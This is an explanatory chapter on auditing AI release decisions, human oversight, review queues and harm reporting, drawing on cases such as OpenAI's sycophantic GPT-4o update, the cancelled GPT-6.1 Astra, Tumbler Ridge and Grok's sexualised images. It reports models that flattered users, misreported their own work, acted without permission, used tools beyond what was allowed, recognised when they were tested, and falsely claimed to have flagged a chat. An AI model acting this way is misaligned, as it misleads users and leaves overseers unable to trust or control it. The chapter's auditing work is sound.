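If the auditor chooses her sample from the committee's folder of approvals, she will examine only releases that went to the committee. She has to start from a record kept by someone else, such as the server logs. Suppose the folder contains twelve approvals from March to August, while the logs show thirty-one changes to the live chatbot. If each approval matches a different change, nineteen changes went live without approval, and the auditor takes a second sample from those.

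Many of the nineteen will be spelling corrections that the policy exempts. For the rest, she asks who classified the change as minor and whether that person was also under pressure to release it. Server logs will not show every release, so she can also check advertising campaigns and contracts with business customers for new groups of users. Staff accounts and the AI developer's invoices may reveal internal use that nobody approved. A committee that judges every case well still gives customers little protection if a quarter of the risky changes bypass it.

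### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in its chatbot ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also fuelled anger and urged people towards impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to the company's shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

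OpenAI had several kinds of evidence before it launched the update. Offline tests, in which staff run a model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good. The company also ran an A/B test, giving the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Experienced model designers spent time talking to the model in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but these testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy.

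OpenAI then had to decide whether a few testers' impressions were reason enough to hold back an update with good results. It launched the update because the trial users had responded well, and a week later described this as "the wrong call".

The user trial was weaker evidence than it appeared. During training, OpenAI had added a new signal that rewarded the model for answers that users gave a thumbs-up, and thumbs-up ratings were also one of the measures in its A/B tests. A model trained to win approval will probably do well in a test of approval, whether or not its answers have improved. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* similarly describes sycophancy as fitting answers to the quirks of human evaluators so that the answers look preferable. An auditor could have noticed the overlap by listing the evidence and asking where each item came from.

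According to OpenAI, several changes had each looked beneficial on their own but together weakened the main reward signal that had limited sycophancy. Staff had tested many of these changes separately before combining them, so an auditor would give more weight to the tests of the combined model.

Staff watched the update in use for two days, and by Sunday 27 April they could see that something was wrong. Late that night, to reduce the worst effects, they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday they began to restore the earlier version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing new faults.

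In the first account, OpenAI attributes the problem to training that put too much weight on short-term feedback, and does not mention the testers' doubts. In the second, from 2 May, it discloses those doubts and its decision to launch despite them. A reader of the first account would conclude that OpenAI needed to train its models differently, while a reader of the second would also see a weakness in how it decided to release the model. OpenAI does not say in either account who made that decision, which is one of the first things an auditor would ask.

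OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to treat deception, hallucination, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch. It also committed to blocking launches based on testers' judgement, even when user trials look good. In some cases, it planned to let volunteers try updates before launch. OpenAI had not announced the April update because it expected the effects to be subtle, but said it would announce such updates in future and explain their known limitations.

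An auditor who reconstructed the release of an earlier GPT-4o update might have found nothing wrong, because staff could follow the whole procedure without testing for sycophancy. Examining the gate's design would have been more useful. OpenAI's published Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy. The auditor could have listed everything the Model Spec discourages and asked which test for each item could stop a launch. Sycophancy had no such test. OpenAI did test for hallucination and deception, but mostly used the results to track overall progress.

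The auditor could have found this gap without access to the model. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time and could have pointed her to it. She would probably have found other gaps too, and could not have known which would cause trouble first. She could also have asked what the procedure required when testers and test scores disagreed and, if it did not cover that situation, reported the omission before any update went wrong.

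### What one cancelled release shows

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October (CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026; Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained the decision to Zeff in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026). She said the model was less consistently truthful than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, and more prone to continue tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

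OpenAI's decision to cancel the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra fits the promises it made after the GPT-4o update. A poor result for deception helped to block this launch in 2026, though it would not normally have blocked one in early 2025. OpenAI had also promised to stop a launch when the scores looked good and only the testers were uneasy, as they were in April 2025. That promise is harder to keep, and the cancellation is no evidence that OpenAI would keep it, because Astra did badly on the company's own tests.

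The cancellation shows that OpenAI is able to stop a release even when the model is better than earlier ones at completing difficult tasks alone. Outsiders can infer much less about how reliable the release review is. Suppose a company prepares five releases that it ought to stop, and its reviewers have a one-in-five chance of spotting each one. They still have about a two-in-three chance of stopping at least one (1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67). Someone who hears only that the company has cancelled a release cannot easily tell these reviewers from a team that spots nine in ten.

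To tell them apart, an outsider would have to look at what the company did release. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra and two other models, Sol and Luna, in the same month that it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). In November it released GPT-6.2 Astra and a new version of Sol. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses the system card, the safety report that OpenAI published with them. Both models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment, meaning how far a model behaves as people want it to, but they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work.

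OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra partly because its reports to users were less honest than its predecessor's, but released another model whose reports were less complete. The decisions may be consistent, since the second decline may have been much smaller and GPT-6.1 Astra also had the problem with permission. An auditor would ask how large a decline the company tolerates, and whether it wrote that limit down before seeing the results. She would also ask how well the tests still predict behaviour in use, because GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested.

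### Who can halt a release

A release gate is weak if the people who want to launch can overrule the people who object. For the Future of Life Institute's index, a panel of seven experts assessed nine companies, including how they manage release decisions. The panel concluded that even the fuller safety frameworks sometimes don't make clear who has the authority to decide. The table gives the panel's most relevant comment on each company and the company's grade for its safety framework as a whole.

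| Company | Reviewers' finding or recommendation | Framework grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk | B- |
| OpenAI | Remove leadership's ability to override the Safety Advisory Group | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Unclear which internal body can halt deployment independently of executives | C |
| Meta | Make thresholds measurable and establish audits of the framework | C- |
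| xAI | No procedure connects a breach of a threshold to a deployment decision | D |
| Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud | Publish a full framework and governance structure | D- |
| DeepSeek and Mistral | Publish a full framework and governance structure | F |

According to AiNews, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews evidence about severe risks and makes recommendations to the company's leaders. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra does not show whether the group's advice is enough, because when executives accept a decision to stop, nobody learns what would have happened if they had wanted to go ahead. An auditor inside the company could look for past releases on which the group and the executives disagreed, and see who prevailed.

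The Future of Life Institute gathered public documents and news reports up to 3 June 2026 and surveyed the nine companies, five of which responded. The experts graded each company in six areas, with no fixed weights for the 37 indicators, and the institute averaged their grades. None of the indicators is solely about who can halt a release. The closest one also covers independent oversight, safety culture and disclosure, so a framework grade does not measure the release gate alone.

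The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' official reports and has to assume they are truthful. Its findings therefore mainly describe release gates as companies document them. A company could have a strict gate without publishing anything about it, or ignore the admirable framework it has published. When a company publishes little, the index gives customers and regulators a reason to ask who can stop a launch.

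### Whether audits slow releases

Companies object that they cannot wait for an auditor every time they change a system. Even a limited outside audit takes weeks, and OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in less than a year. Waiting can also prolong harm. Users would have been worse off if OpenAI had needed an auditor's approval to introduce the new system prompt on 27 April or to return to the earlier version. These are good reasons not to audit every change in advance.

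The objection that audits delay releases has less force when the auditor examines the process between releases. She can reconstruct four decisions from the past six months without holding up the next launch. This also protects her independence, because an auditor who signs off each launch becomes part of the approval process and can no longer give assurance on it. In emergencies, the company can let staff act first and require a review within a few days. The auditor then checks whether staff used the emergency route for anything that was not an emergency. The drawback of auditing between releases is that a bad release may reach users before she finds the weakness in the process that allowed it.

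Staged release, which starts with a small share of users, can reduce the harm a release causes. But OpenAI tried its April update on a small group, found the results encouraging, and went ahead with a full rollout that took two days. Stages help only if staff measure the relevant harm and wait long enough for it to appear. An auditor can check how long each stage lasted, what staff measured, and whether they have ever stopped a release between stages.

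The case for an audit before launch is strongest when a company could not undo the damage. The pharmacy chain can replace a bad leaflet the same afternoon it discovers the problem and contact the customers who saw it. But if a developer releases a model that can find and exploit unknown security flaws, withdrawing the model later will not recover any data that attackers have already used it to steal.

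## Auditing oversight of a system in use

After a release, a company depends on people to notice when the system goes wrong and to step in. Companies and lawmakers use the term "human oversight" for very different jobs of this kind. At the pharmacy chain, a pharmacist might check each answer about children's doses before the customer sees it. A digital team might watch errors and complaint numbers across the whole service. The directors might read a quarterly paper on the work of both groups. An auditor tests these jobs separately, because a pharmacist's careful checks don't make up for a failure to monitor the whole service at weekends.

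*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity meant to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when necessary, and the oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe. This criterion is demanding because a company can prove that it appointed and trained five reviewers without showing that they reduced harm.

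One example is a hospital where software looks for bleeding in brain scans. A radiologist corrects the report on one patient, while a system designer watches for a slow decline in accuracy over many scans and retrains the software. A compliance officer can use patients' reports to insist on retraining. Managers and the board supervise all three.

### What each kind of oversight needs

According to Gaube and colleagues, an overseer can intervene only if she understands that something is wrong and has enough control to change it. They say oversight also depends on skills, motivation, working time and clear responsibilities, among other things. An auditor can turn these into four conditions and test each one at the pharmacy chain.

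| Condition | Pharmacist checking single answers | Team watching the whole service | Managers and board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Ask her to judge sample answers using only what is on her screen | Plant a known fault in a test copy and see whether an alert appears | Compare the board papers with the incident log for the same months |
| Time | Compare her daily caseload with the time a careful check takes | Measure the delay between an alert and the first action, including at weekends | Check when directors received the papers and how long they discussed them |
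| Competence | Give her answers that contain known errors | Ask staff to diagnose an old failure from the original data | Ask directors what they would conclude from a sudden fall in complaints |
| Authority | Find answers she blocked and check that they stayed blocked | Run a drill in which the night shift has to switch the chatbot off | Look for a case in which directors changed or refused a manager's plan |

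Auditors will find it difficult to judge staff's authority from documents alone. A written policy may allow night-shift staff to switch off a chatbot, while they all believe they have to phone a manager first. A drill would reveal this within minutes.

The auditor also needs to know how much the company expects of its overseers. Gaube and colleagues describe three levels of ambition. In a handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence, as a remote operator might with a driverless car. Error detection is harder, because the person must spot wrong outputs that may look normal. The most ambitious aim is for the person and the system together to do better than either would alone, which requires the person to reject wrong outputs and accept correct ones. A hospital that has tested only whether radiologists can work through a software outage has no evidence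 that they notice when the software misses a haemorrhage.

### When a person in the loop changes nothing

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk systems, partly to deal with risks that technical safeguards cannot remove. This requirement depends on people being able to do so. Gaube and colleagues cite research in which overseers failed to detect wrong outputs or intervene effectively, and introduced errors and biases of their own. They also cite Ben Green's 2022 work to support the point that in some settings no person could provide this oversight.

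They are most worried about an "illusion of human control", in which people are responsible for preventing harm but don't have the means to do it. Suppose the pharmacist sees only the chatbot's answer, not the customer's question, and has eight seconds before the answer goes out. She will approve nearly everything. If a child then receives the wrong dose, the log will contain her name and the time of her approval, although she had no real chance of catching the mistake.

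Oversight of this kind can do more damage than none. A manager who knew that nobody was checking the answers might stop the chatbot from taking questions about children's medicines, but allows them because a pharmacist signs off each answer. The chain need not remove the pharmacist, who may still catch the most glaring errors, but it should not count her approval as a safeguard until someone has tested it. If she fails the test, the chain can give her more time and information or stop the chatbot from answering those questions.

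### Testing whether reviewers catch errors

Auditors often start with the override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers reject or change. A low rate might mean that the system is accurate. It might also mean that reviewers trust the system too much, that they are avoiding a rejection form that takes ten minutes to fill in, or that their manager questions everyone who slows down the queue. Auditors cannot tell which of these explanations apply from the override rate alone.

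An auditor can test whether reviewers catch a system's mistakes by using seeded errors, which are wrong outputs deliberately placed among the normal ones. In an invented example, two hospitals use software to look for bleeding in brain scans, and radiologists at both reject 10 results in every 1,000. But when the auditor adds 50 scans with wrong results at each hospital, radiologists at the first catch 45 of them, or 90 per cent, while those at the second catch 10, or 20 per cent.

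The override rate was 1 per cent at both hospitals, but she can now estimate how many real errors the radiologists missed at each. If those at the first hospital catch 90 per cent of errors and rejected 10 results, the software made about 11 errors (10 ÷ 0.9) and they missed one. At the second hospital, the same calculation gives about 50 errors (10 ÷ 0.2), of which the radiologists missed 40.

The estimate assumes that the radiologists' 10 rejections were all correct and that the seeded errors were about as hard to spot as the real ones. The auditor can check the first assumption by having a specialist reread the rejected scans. To meet the second, she should seed errors taken from past failures of the same software, since invented ones tend to be too obvious. She should also check how often radiologists reject correct results, because a radiologist who rejects everything will catch every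 error without being able to tell correct results from wrong ones.

Seeded errors must not reach patients or customers, so the auditor runs the test on a copy of the system or removes each error before anyone can act on it. Reviewers should know that such tests take place, but not when. If they can recognise a test case, perhaps because it has no patient number, the auditor will learn little about how they review ordinary cases.

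As a second check, the auditor can measure how long reviewers spend on each decision. If a careful reading takes two minutes and the median approval takes nine seconds, most approvals cannot have involved a careful reading. Long times are less informative, because a reviewer may have left the screen open while doing something else. The auditor can also compare times from the first and last hours of a shift, or from Monday mornings and Friday afternoons.

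### When there is too much to read

Competent reviewers with full authority can still fail if they have too much to read. In another invented example, software flags 12,000 chatbot conversations a day for possible violence or self-harm. A proper review takes six minutes, so reading them all would take 1,200 hours a day. The company has 40 reviewers who each manage seven productive hours a day, or 280 hours in total. That is enough time to review 2,800 conversations, 23 per cent of those flagged. The company would need 172 reviewers to read them all.

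If the company nevertheless reports that its staff review every flagged conversation, the auditor can divide the 280 hours by the 12,000 conversations, which gives 84 seconds each. Either the reviews are much shorter than six minutes or "review" includes something other than a person reading.

The auditor then asks in what order people read the conversations. If they start with the oldest, the queue grows by 9,200 a day. After ten days it contains 92,000 conversations, and a new one will wait about 33 days. If they start with the newest, they reach some conversations within minutes, but they will probably never read the ones they miss on the first day. An average waiting time would hide this if the company calculates it only from conversations that someone read.

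Most companies in this position would have software rank the conversations by risk, which helps if the ranking is good. Suppose 60 of the 12,000 conversations are truly dangerous. Reviewers who read 2,800 at random would find about 14 of them. If the ranking puts 50 of them in the top 2,800, reviewers will read those 50 and miss the other 10.

The auditor must look for the missing 10 among the 9,200 conversations that nobody read, and a small sample may not be enough. If she reads 500 at random, she has a 57 per cent chance of finding none of the 10. If all 500 are harmless, she can say with 95 per cent confidence only that that day's unread conversations included fewer than about 55 dangerous ones. She would do better to draw a larger sample from just below the cut-off, where the ranking is most likely to have gone wrong, and to search for accounts that later turned up in complaints or police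 requests.

She also asks how long a dangerous conversation waits at each stage, including the time between a reviewer's decision and any action. For example, a reviewer may read a threat within ten minutes on a Sunday but pass it to a specialist who does not work that day.

### How OpenAI reviews flagged chats

OpenAI describes its review process in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). Software first flags conversations or accounts that may break OpenAI's rules. Trained staff then read the flagged material in context, including earlier behaviour, and may dismiss the case, escalate it or ban the user. A small share of cases goes to a deeper investigation, which uses structured criteria to assess the level of risk. If the company finds an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", it notifies the police. Users can appeal against enforcement decisions.

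An auditor can use the description to decide where to count cases. She would want to know how many entered and left each stage in a given month, how long they waited, and how many the staff never opened. OpenAI published none of these numbers with its description.

Some evidence suggests that the reviewers are overstretched. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that has to go through millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up. In a 2025 statement quoted by Al-Sibai, OpenAI itself referred to a "small team" that reviews users' plans to harm others. A small team can be adequate if the software sends it few cases. An auditor could determine whether the team is large enough by applying the arithmetic from the invented example to the queue records and staff rota.

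Reviewers also depend on what the company has decided to look for. A New York Times investigation, which the Khaleej Times republished as *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, found that OpenAI had not seen how many disturbing conversations were taking place. OpenAI's investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. An auditor who tested only whether staff handled existing cases well could have missed this gap. To find it, she would have needed to compare what the software searched for with the harms that users, doctors and journalists were reporting.

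Users may wrongly believe that someone is monitoring their conversations. Fortune (2025) reported on Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who studied one user's long and delusional exchange with ChatGPT. The chatbot repeatedly and falsely told the user that it had flagged their conversation to OpenAI. An auditor can search a sample of chats for such statements and check whether each has a matching case in the review queue.

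Staff who watch a whole service also need a way to get changes made. According to the version of the Times investigation published by the MIT Media Lab, safety researchers suggested prompting people to take a break during very long sessions with ChatGPT. They were unsure how hard to press the product team, and some colleagues thought the study behind the idea was too small and poorly designed. The suggestion lapsed for months, until reports emerged of severe effects on some users. The colleagues' doubts may have been reasonable, but an auditor would ask whether anyone with authority had weighed them and made a decision.

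Alerts to people outside the company need testing as well. OpenAI says it may notify parents who have linked their account to their teenager's if its system and human reviewers detect signs of acute distress. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report that found failures in this safeguard. An auditor could create linked test accounts, enter messages that should trigger an alert, and time how long the alert takes to arrive. If no alert arrived, she would find out whether the software missed the messages, a reviewer dismissed them or the notification failed to send.

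### The Tumbler Ridge account

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and wounded several others in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia (Ali, *B.C. reviewing legal options against OpenAI in Tumbler Ridge tragedy*). OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months earlier. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that its software had detected the account in June 2025. A human reviewer then considered whether to inform the police. OpenAI decided that it had not seen "credible and imminent planning" and did not inform them.

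The software and the reviewer had therefore both picked out the right account. Who decided not to call the police, and on what grounds, is still disputed. Families and other plaintiffs have sued the company. They allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat of gun violence and recommended telling the Canadian police, but that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and policy, overruled the recommendation (OPB, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026). OpenAI executive Jason Kwon said it was "absolutely false" that Chris Lehane, who leads that team, was involved in the original decision (Claims Journal, 2026).

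An auditor with access to the case file could resolve much of this. She would look for the reviewer's original recommendation, any later edits, the name of the person who closed the case and the criteria in force that day. She would also ask who had the power to decide. In its 2025 statement, OpenAI said that its reviewers were authorised to take action, "including banning accounts", but then wrote that "we may refer" a case to the police, which leaves open who decides. If a reviewer can ban a user but needs an executive's permission to call the police, she cannot take the step that might protect someone else on her own authority.

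A company has good reason to require a second opinion, because a wrong referral can bring armed police to the door of someone who was writing a crime novel. The auditor would check whether the second person had relevant expertise, saw the full conversation and recorded a reason. She would also look at other cases to see whether executives overruled recommendations more often when a referral might embarrass the company.

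After the police released the attacker's name, OpenAI discovered that the attacker had evaded its ban by using a second account, despite a system meant to detect banned users who return. An auditor could test that system by banning some test accounts and trying to register again with the same details, then with slightly different ones.

OpenAI has since made its referral criteria more flexible, because a user may be dangerous without spelling out a target, a method and a time. O'Leary wrote that the company would have referred the account under the new rules. Other accounts that OpenAI banned under the old rules may also meet the new criteria, so an auditor would apply them to a sample of those accounts and check whether staff had gone back to any that now qualified.

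Moon (2026) reports in *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* that the Canadian province sued OpenAI in September 2026 for failing to notify the authorities. The province's privacy commissioner also ordered the company to produce documents about the case, and OpenAI is challenging the order, according to The Canadian Press (2026) in *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*.

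### Two hundred referrals in a quarter

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September, and said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots. In *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, Rijo (2026) points out that the company gave no figure for earlier quarters and no breakdown by country, type of threat or outcome. OpenAI also didn't say how many conversations the referrals came from.

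The two hundred referrals show that the police referral process is in use, but not whether OpenAI refers the right people. They might cover nearly all the credible threats on ChatGPT or a small fraction of them, and some might concern people who were never dangerous. To judge this, an auditor would need a sample of cases that reviewers declined to refer and information from the police about what happened after each referral.

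In one of the two cases that OpenAI linked to as examples, the Brazilian authorities arrested a farmer whom they accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI had passed information to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil. The man spent 54 days in custody before his release with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and says OpenAI handed over only what the man had typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If the lawyer is right about the missing replies, investigators had to judge the man's intentions from only his side of the conversation. An auditor could compare what OpenAI's reviewers read with what the company sent to the police.

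OpenAI plans to publish a community safety report every six months, starting in early 2027. It has promised "relevant data" and anonymised examples but has not committed to particular measures. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) notes that the October announcement gave no numbers for banned accounts or for chats that ChatGPT had ended. If OpenAI chooses its measures after seeing the results, readers will have trouble telling whether its oversight has improved. An auditor could ask it to choose the measures in advance and include unflattering ones, such as the age of the oldest unread case.

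### What reaches the board

A board can supervise oversight only through what managers tell it. If the directors of the company with 40 reviewers learn only that staff handled 2,800 flagged conversations a day and met their six-minute target, they will probably be satisfied. They also need to know that another 9,200 went unread each day, and to see the results of seeded-error tests and a list of cases in which a manager overruled a reviewer's safety recommendation.

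The auditor can trace reports of a few serious cases from the review queue up to the directors and note where each report is dropped or changed. "Three credible threats unread for nine days" may become "some delays in the review queue" in a manager's summary and then a green square on the directors' dashboard. Each person may have shortened the message in good faith. The auditor then asks the directors what they thought the green square meant and what they would have done if they had seen the original sentence.

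Directors also need to ask about systems that no customer uses. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues noted that outside assurance at the leading AI developers mostly did not cover the risks of using models internally before release. In October 2026, METR reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents. OpenAI says it now monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

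## Reports of harm: who makes them and which go missing

A company's reviewers and alerts will miss some failures, and the company learns about many of those only when somebody reports them. The reports differ in who sends them and what the sender wants.

### One event and four kinds of report

In a complaint, someone tells an organisation that it hurt or wronged them and expects an answer. In an appeal, a person asks the organisation to reverse a decision, such as rejecting an application or closing an account. In a flaw report, a researcher describes a fault that could affect other people, whether or not it has hurt anyone yet. In a legally required incident report, the organisation itself tells an authority about an event that has crossed a legal threshold.

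In an invented example, a clinic uses AI software to rank requests for urgent appointments. A man writes that his chest feels tight, and the software gives him an appointment for the following week. His wife phones the clinic that afternoon to appeal against the decision. He has a heart attack that evening, and she sends a complaint. A month later, a university researcher finds that the software gives lower priority to patients who write "tight" instead of "pain", and sends the developer a flaw report. If the rules on serious incidents cover the software, the developer may also have to report the heart attack to an authority.

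The four reports of the heart attack may end up with a receptionist, the complaints office, the developer's engineers and its lawyers. An auditor who reads only the complaints log will find one of them. If she adds up all the logs without matching them, she will count the heart attack four times.

Suppose instead that the tightness passes and the man only has a frightening night at home. He is not ill enough for an incident report. He doesn't think of appealing until the day of his appointment. The researcher never tests the word he used. He mentions the delay to the doctor, who sympathises but writes nothing down. The clinic has no record that the software misjudged him, and the software will give the next patient with a tight chest the same low priority.

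### Where reports get lost

A more serious harm can also disappear before it reaches the log. The table follows some reports about the pharmacy chain's chatbot.

| Point of loss | What happens at the pharmacy chain | What an auditor can try |
|---|---|---|
| The person doesn't know that AI was involved | A caller takes the synthetic voice for a pharmacist and blames her own memory when the dose turns out to be wrong | Find wrong answers in the call records and ask those customers what they noticed |
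| The person finds no channel | The thumbs-down button exists only on the website | Ask volunteers to report a harm by phone and count how many succeed |
| The person is not a user | The form demands a conversation number, which the daughter doesn't have | File a test report without an account |
| The language is unsupported | A message in Polish waits for a translator whom nobody has hired | Send matching test reports in several languages and see which reach the log |
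| The person fears retaliation | A patient keeps quiet because the village has no other pharmacy | Ask patient groups about complaints that people decided not to send |
| Staff choose the wrong category | "Your bot nearly killed my mother" goes into a folder for product feedback | Read a random sample of the feedback messages |

Modest losses at each obstacle compound. If each of the six obstacles stops 20 per cent of the reports that reach it, only 26 per cent of all reports reach the log (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). Removing one obstacle raises the share to only 33 per cent.

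This calculation assumes that the obstacles are unrelated, but they often affect the same people. An elderly patient who speaks only Polish may also have no account and depend on the one pharmacy in her village. The log could then record a reasonable share of all harms but almost none of the harms to people like her.

The feedback folder is the easiest place to look, because the company already has the messages. If an auditor reads a random 400 of the folder's 40,000 messages and six describe a harm, the folder probably contains about 600 harm reports that never reached the log. Because this estimate is based on only six reports, the true figure could be anywhere from about 200 to 1,300.

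People who don't know what happened to them are harder to find. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They linked 50 members to deepfake pornography, including about one in six of the women. The count is broad, because they found live manipulated images of only eight members, all women, while many of the others appeared only in leftover search results or on pages advertising tools that make such images. They criticise EU rules for relying on victims to find and report the images, which a politician cannot do unless she searches these sites for her own name.

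Other people know what they have seen but have no good way to report it. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had not given users adequate tools to report scam adverts on Facebook and Instagram, some of which use AI-generated content to impersonate public figures. Meta can still contest the finding.

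Companies are especially likely to overlook people who never chose to use the product. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) argue that internal audits tend to put the concerns of regulators and customers first, mainly to reduce the company's legal risk. For example, a company that sells policing software listens to police officers, but residents of the neighbourhoods they patrol may want something different. If the company's reporting form is inside the software, only the officers can use it.

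### The Grok images

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, a sister company of the social network X. According to the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), users could ask the @Grok account to edit pictures in public threads from about April 2025. On 23 and 24 December, xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including pictures other people had posted. Users soon produced sexualised images of real people on a large scale, targeting women and children in particular.

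People could appear in these images without having an account with X or xAI. Someone else might have posted the original photograph years earlier. If a user made the image in the separate Grok app, nobody else could see it unless the user shared a link, so the person shown might never find out.

X told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that, by 6 March 2026, it had removed 126 posts after reports from users in Canada, having identified them as containing child sexual abuse material or intimate images made without consent. xAI could not give a comparable figure for its separate app because it had no reliable way to produce one. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok had generated about 3 million sexualised images worldwide between 29 December and 8 January, including more than 23,000 of children. The commissioner took no position on the exact volume.

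The two figures are not directly comparable. The 126 posts exclude anything X found in its own searches and any reports it rejected. The campaign group's estimate covers the whole world, and some of the images may have broken no rule. But if one in a hundred of the images showed someone in Canada, that would be 30,000 images. Even if nine-tenths of those were permissible, the 126 removals would be only about 4 per cent of the remaining 3,000. The one-in-a-hundred share is an assumption, but it would have to be a large overestimate for user reports to account for most of the harm.

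X also told the commissioner that its countermeasures had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half. The commissioner objected that X had not said how many violations there were before the cut. An auditor would also ask how X counted violations, because a company that counts only the images it detects can report fewer violations when its detection gets worse.

X says it began its crisis procedure on 28 December, shortly after learning of concerns people had raised in public. The companies blocked the @Grok account from making such images on 8 January and extended the block to the other versions of Grok on 14 January. An auditor would look for the first relevant complaint in X's own records. If it arrived before 28 December, for example on Christmas Day, she would want to know who read it.

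The risk assessments at xAI and X had left both companies poorly prepared for these complaints. xAI had rated the occasional generation of sexualised deepfakes as a "low" risk, given its existing safeguards. None of X's three annual risk reports under EU law assessed Grok (Vergnolle, 2026, *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*). If a company has not recognised a type of harm, its staff may have no category for reports about it.

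The Privacy Commissioner of Canada, Philippe Dufresne, opened the case without waiting for a victim to complain. He recommended that the companies suspend the image tool until they could show that their safeguards worked. They refused, but agreed to an annual outside audit that would include statistics on how well the safeguards perform. Dufresne has since called for privacy laws with fines and binding orders.

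In Britain, the online safety regulator Ofcom (2026) opened an investigation into X on 12 January. By October, it had narrowed the rest of the investigation to illegal content and X's systems for handling reports and complaints, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). Ofcom has warned that current law limits its powers over standalone chatbots, as dig.watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains. Its power to act on an image may therefore depend on whether someone made it on X or in a standalone chatbot app.

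*Canadian Watchdog Finds X's Grok AI Tool Violated Privacy Laws* (2026) is a single entry in the OECD's public monitor of AI incidents, although it concerns millions of images. Anyone who compared companies by counting entries would give it the same weight as an incident with one victim.

### Users and communities as finders of harm

Some users investigate a system themselves. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) examines cases in which ordinary users noticed a problem, told others about it, and then tested possible explanations together. In the best cases, the company eventually fixed the problem.

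One case began when a researcher named Madland tweeted a picture of a video call. The video software had failed to recognise his Black colleague's face and erased him from the call. Twitter's software then cropped the picture so that the preview showed only Madland. Other users uploaded their own pictures, some supporting the suspicion of racial bias and others counting against it. Twitter had tested the software for bias before adopting it, but its staff had not anticipated how people would use it.

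Professional testers may also lack the background to recognise a problem. Shen and colleagues describe a team that spent months removing racial and gender bias from software that captions images. After launch, the team learned that the software was labelling mosques and synagogues as "churches".

These cases show that users can find faults that a company's own tests miss, but not how often. Shen and colleagues chose cases that had attracted attention, and many other attempts may have ended after one ignored post. Much of the investigation also took place in public discussions, so an auditor who reads only the company's log could miss hundreds of test results that users have already published.

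Communities investigated discrimination long before anyone audited algorithms for it. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) traces audit studies to civic groups in the United States in the 1940s and 1950s, although Hartmann and colleagues credit government economists with the first ones. In "community self-surveys", residents trained by researchers collected the evidence themselves. Academics later preferred experiments with fictitious job applications, which they could control more closely.

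The newer method was more precise but covered less of what happened to people. Vecchione and colleagues cite a review of more than 100 studies of racial discrimination in hiring. Only 13 followed applicants as far as a job offer. Most stopped at the interview invitation, although substantial further discrimination occurs after that. A community group that stays in touch with its members can learn what happened at the later stages.

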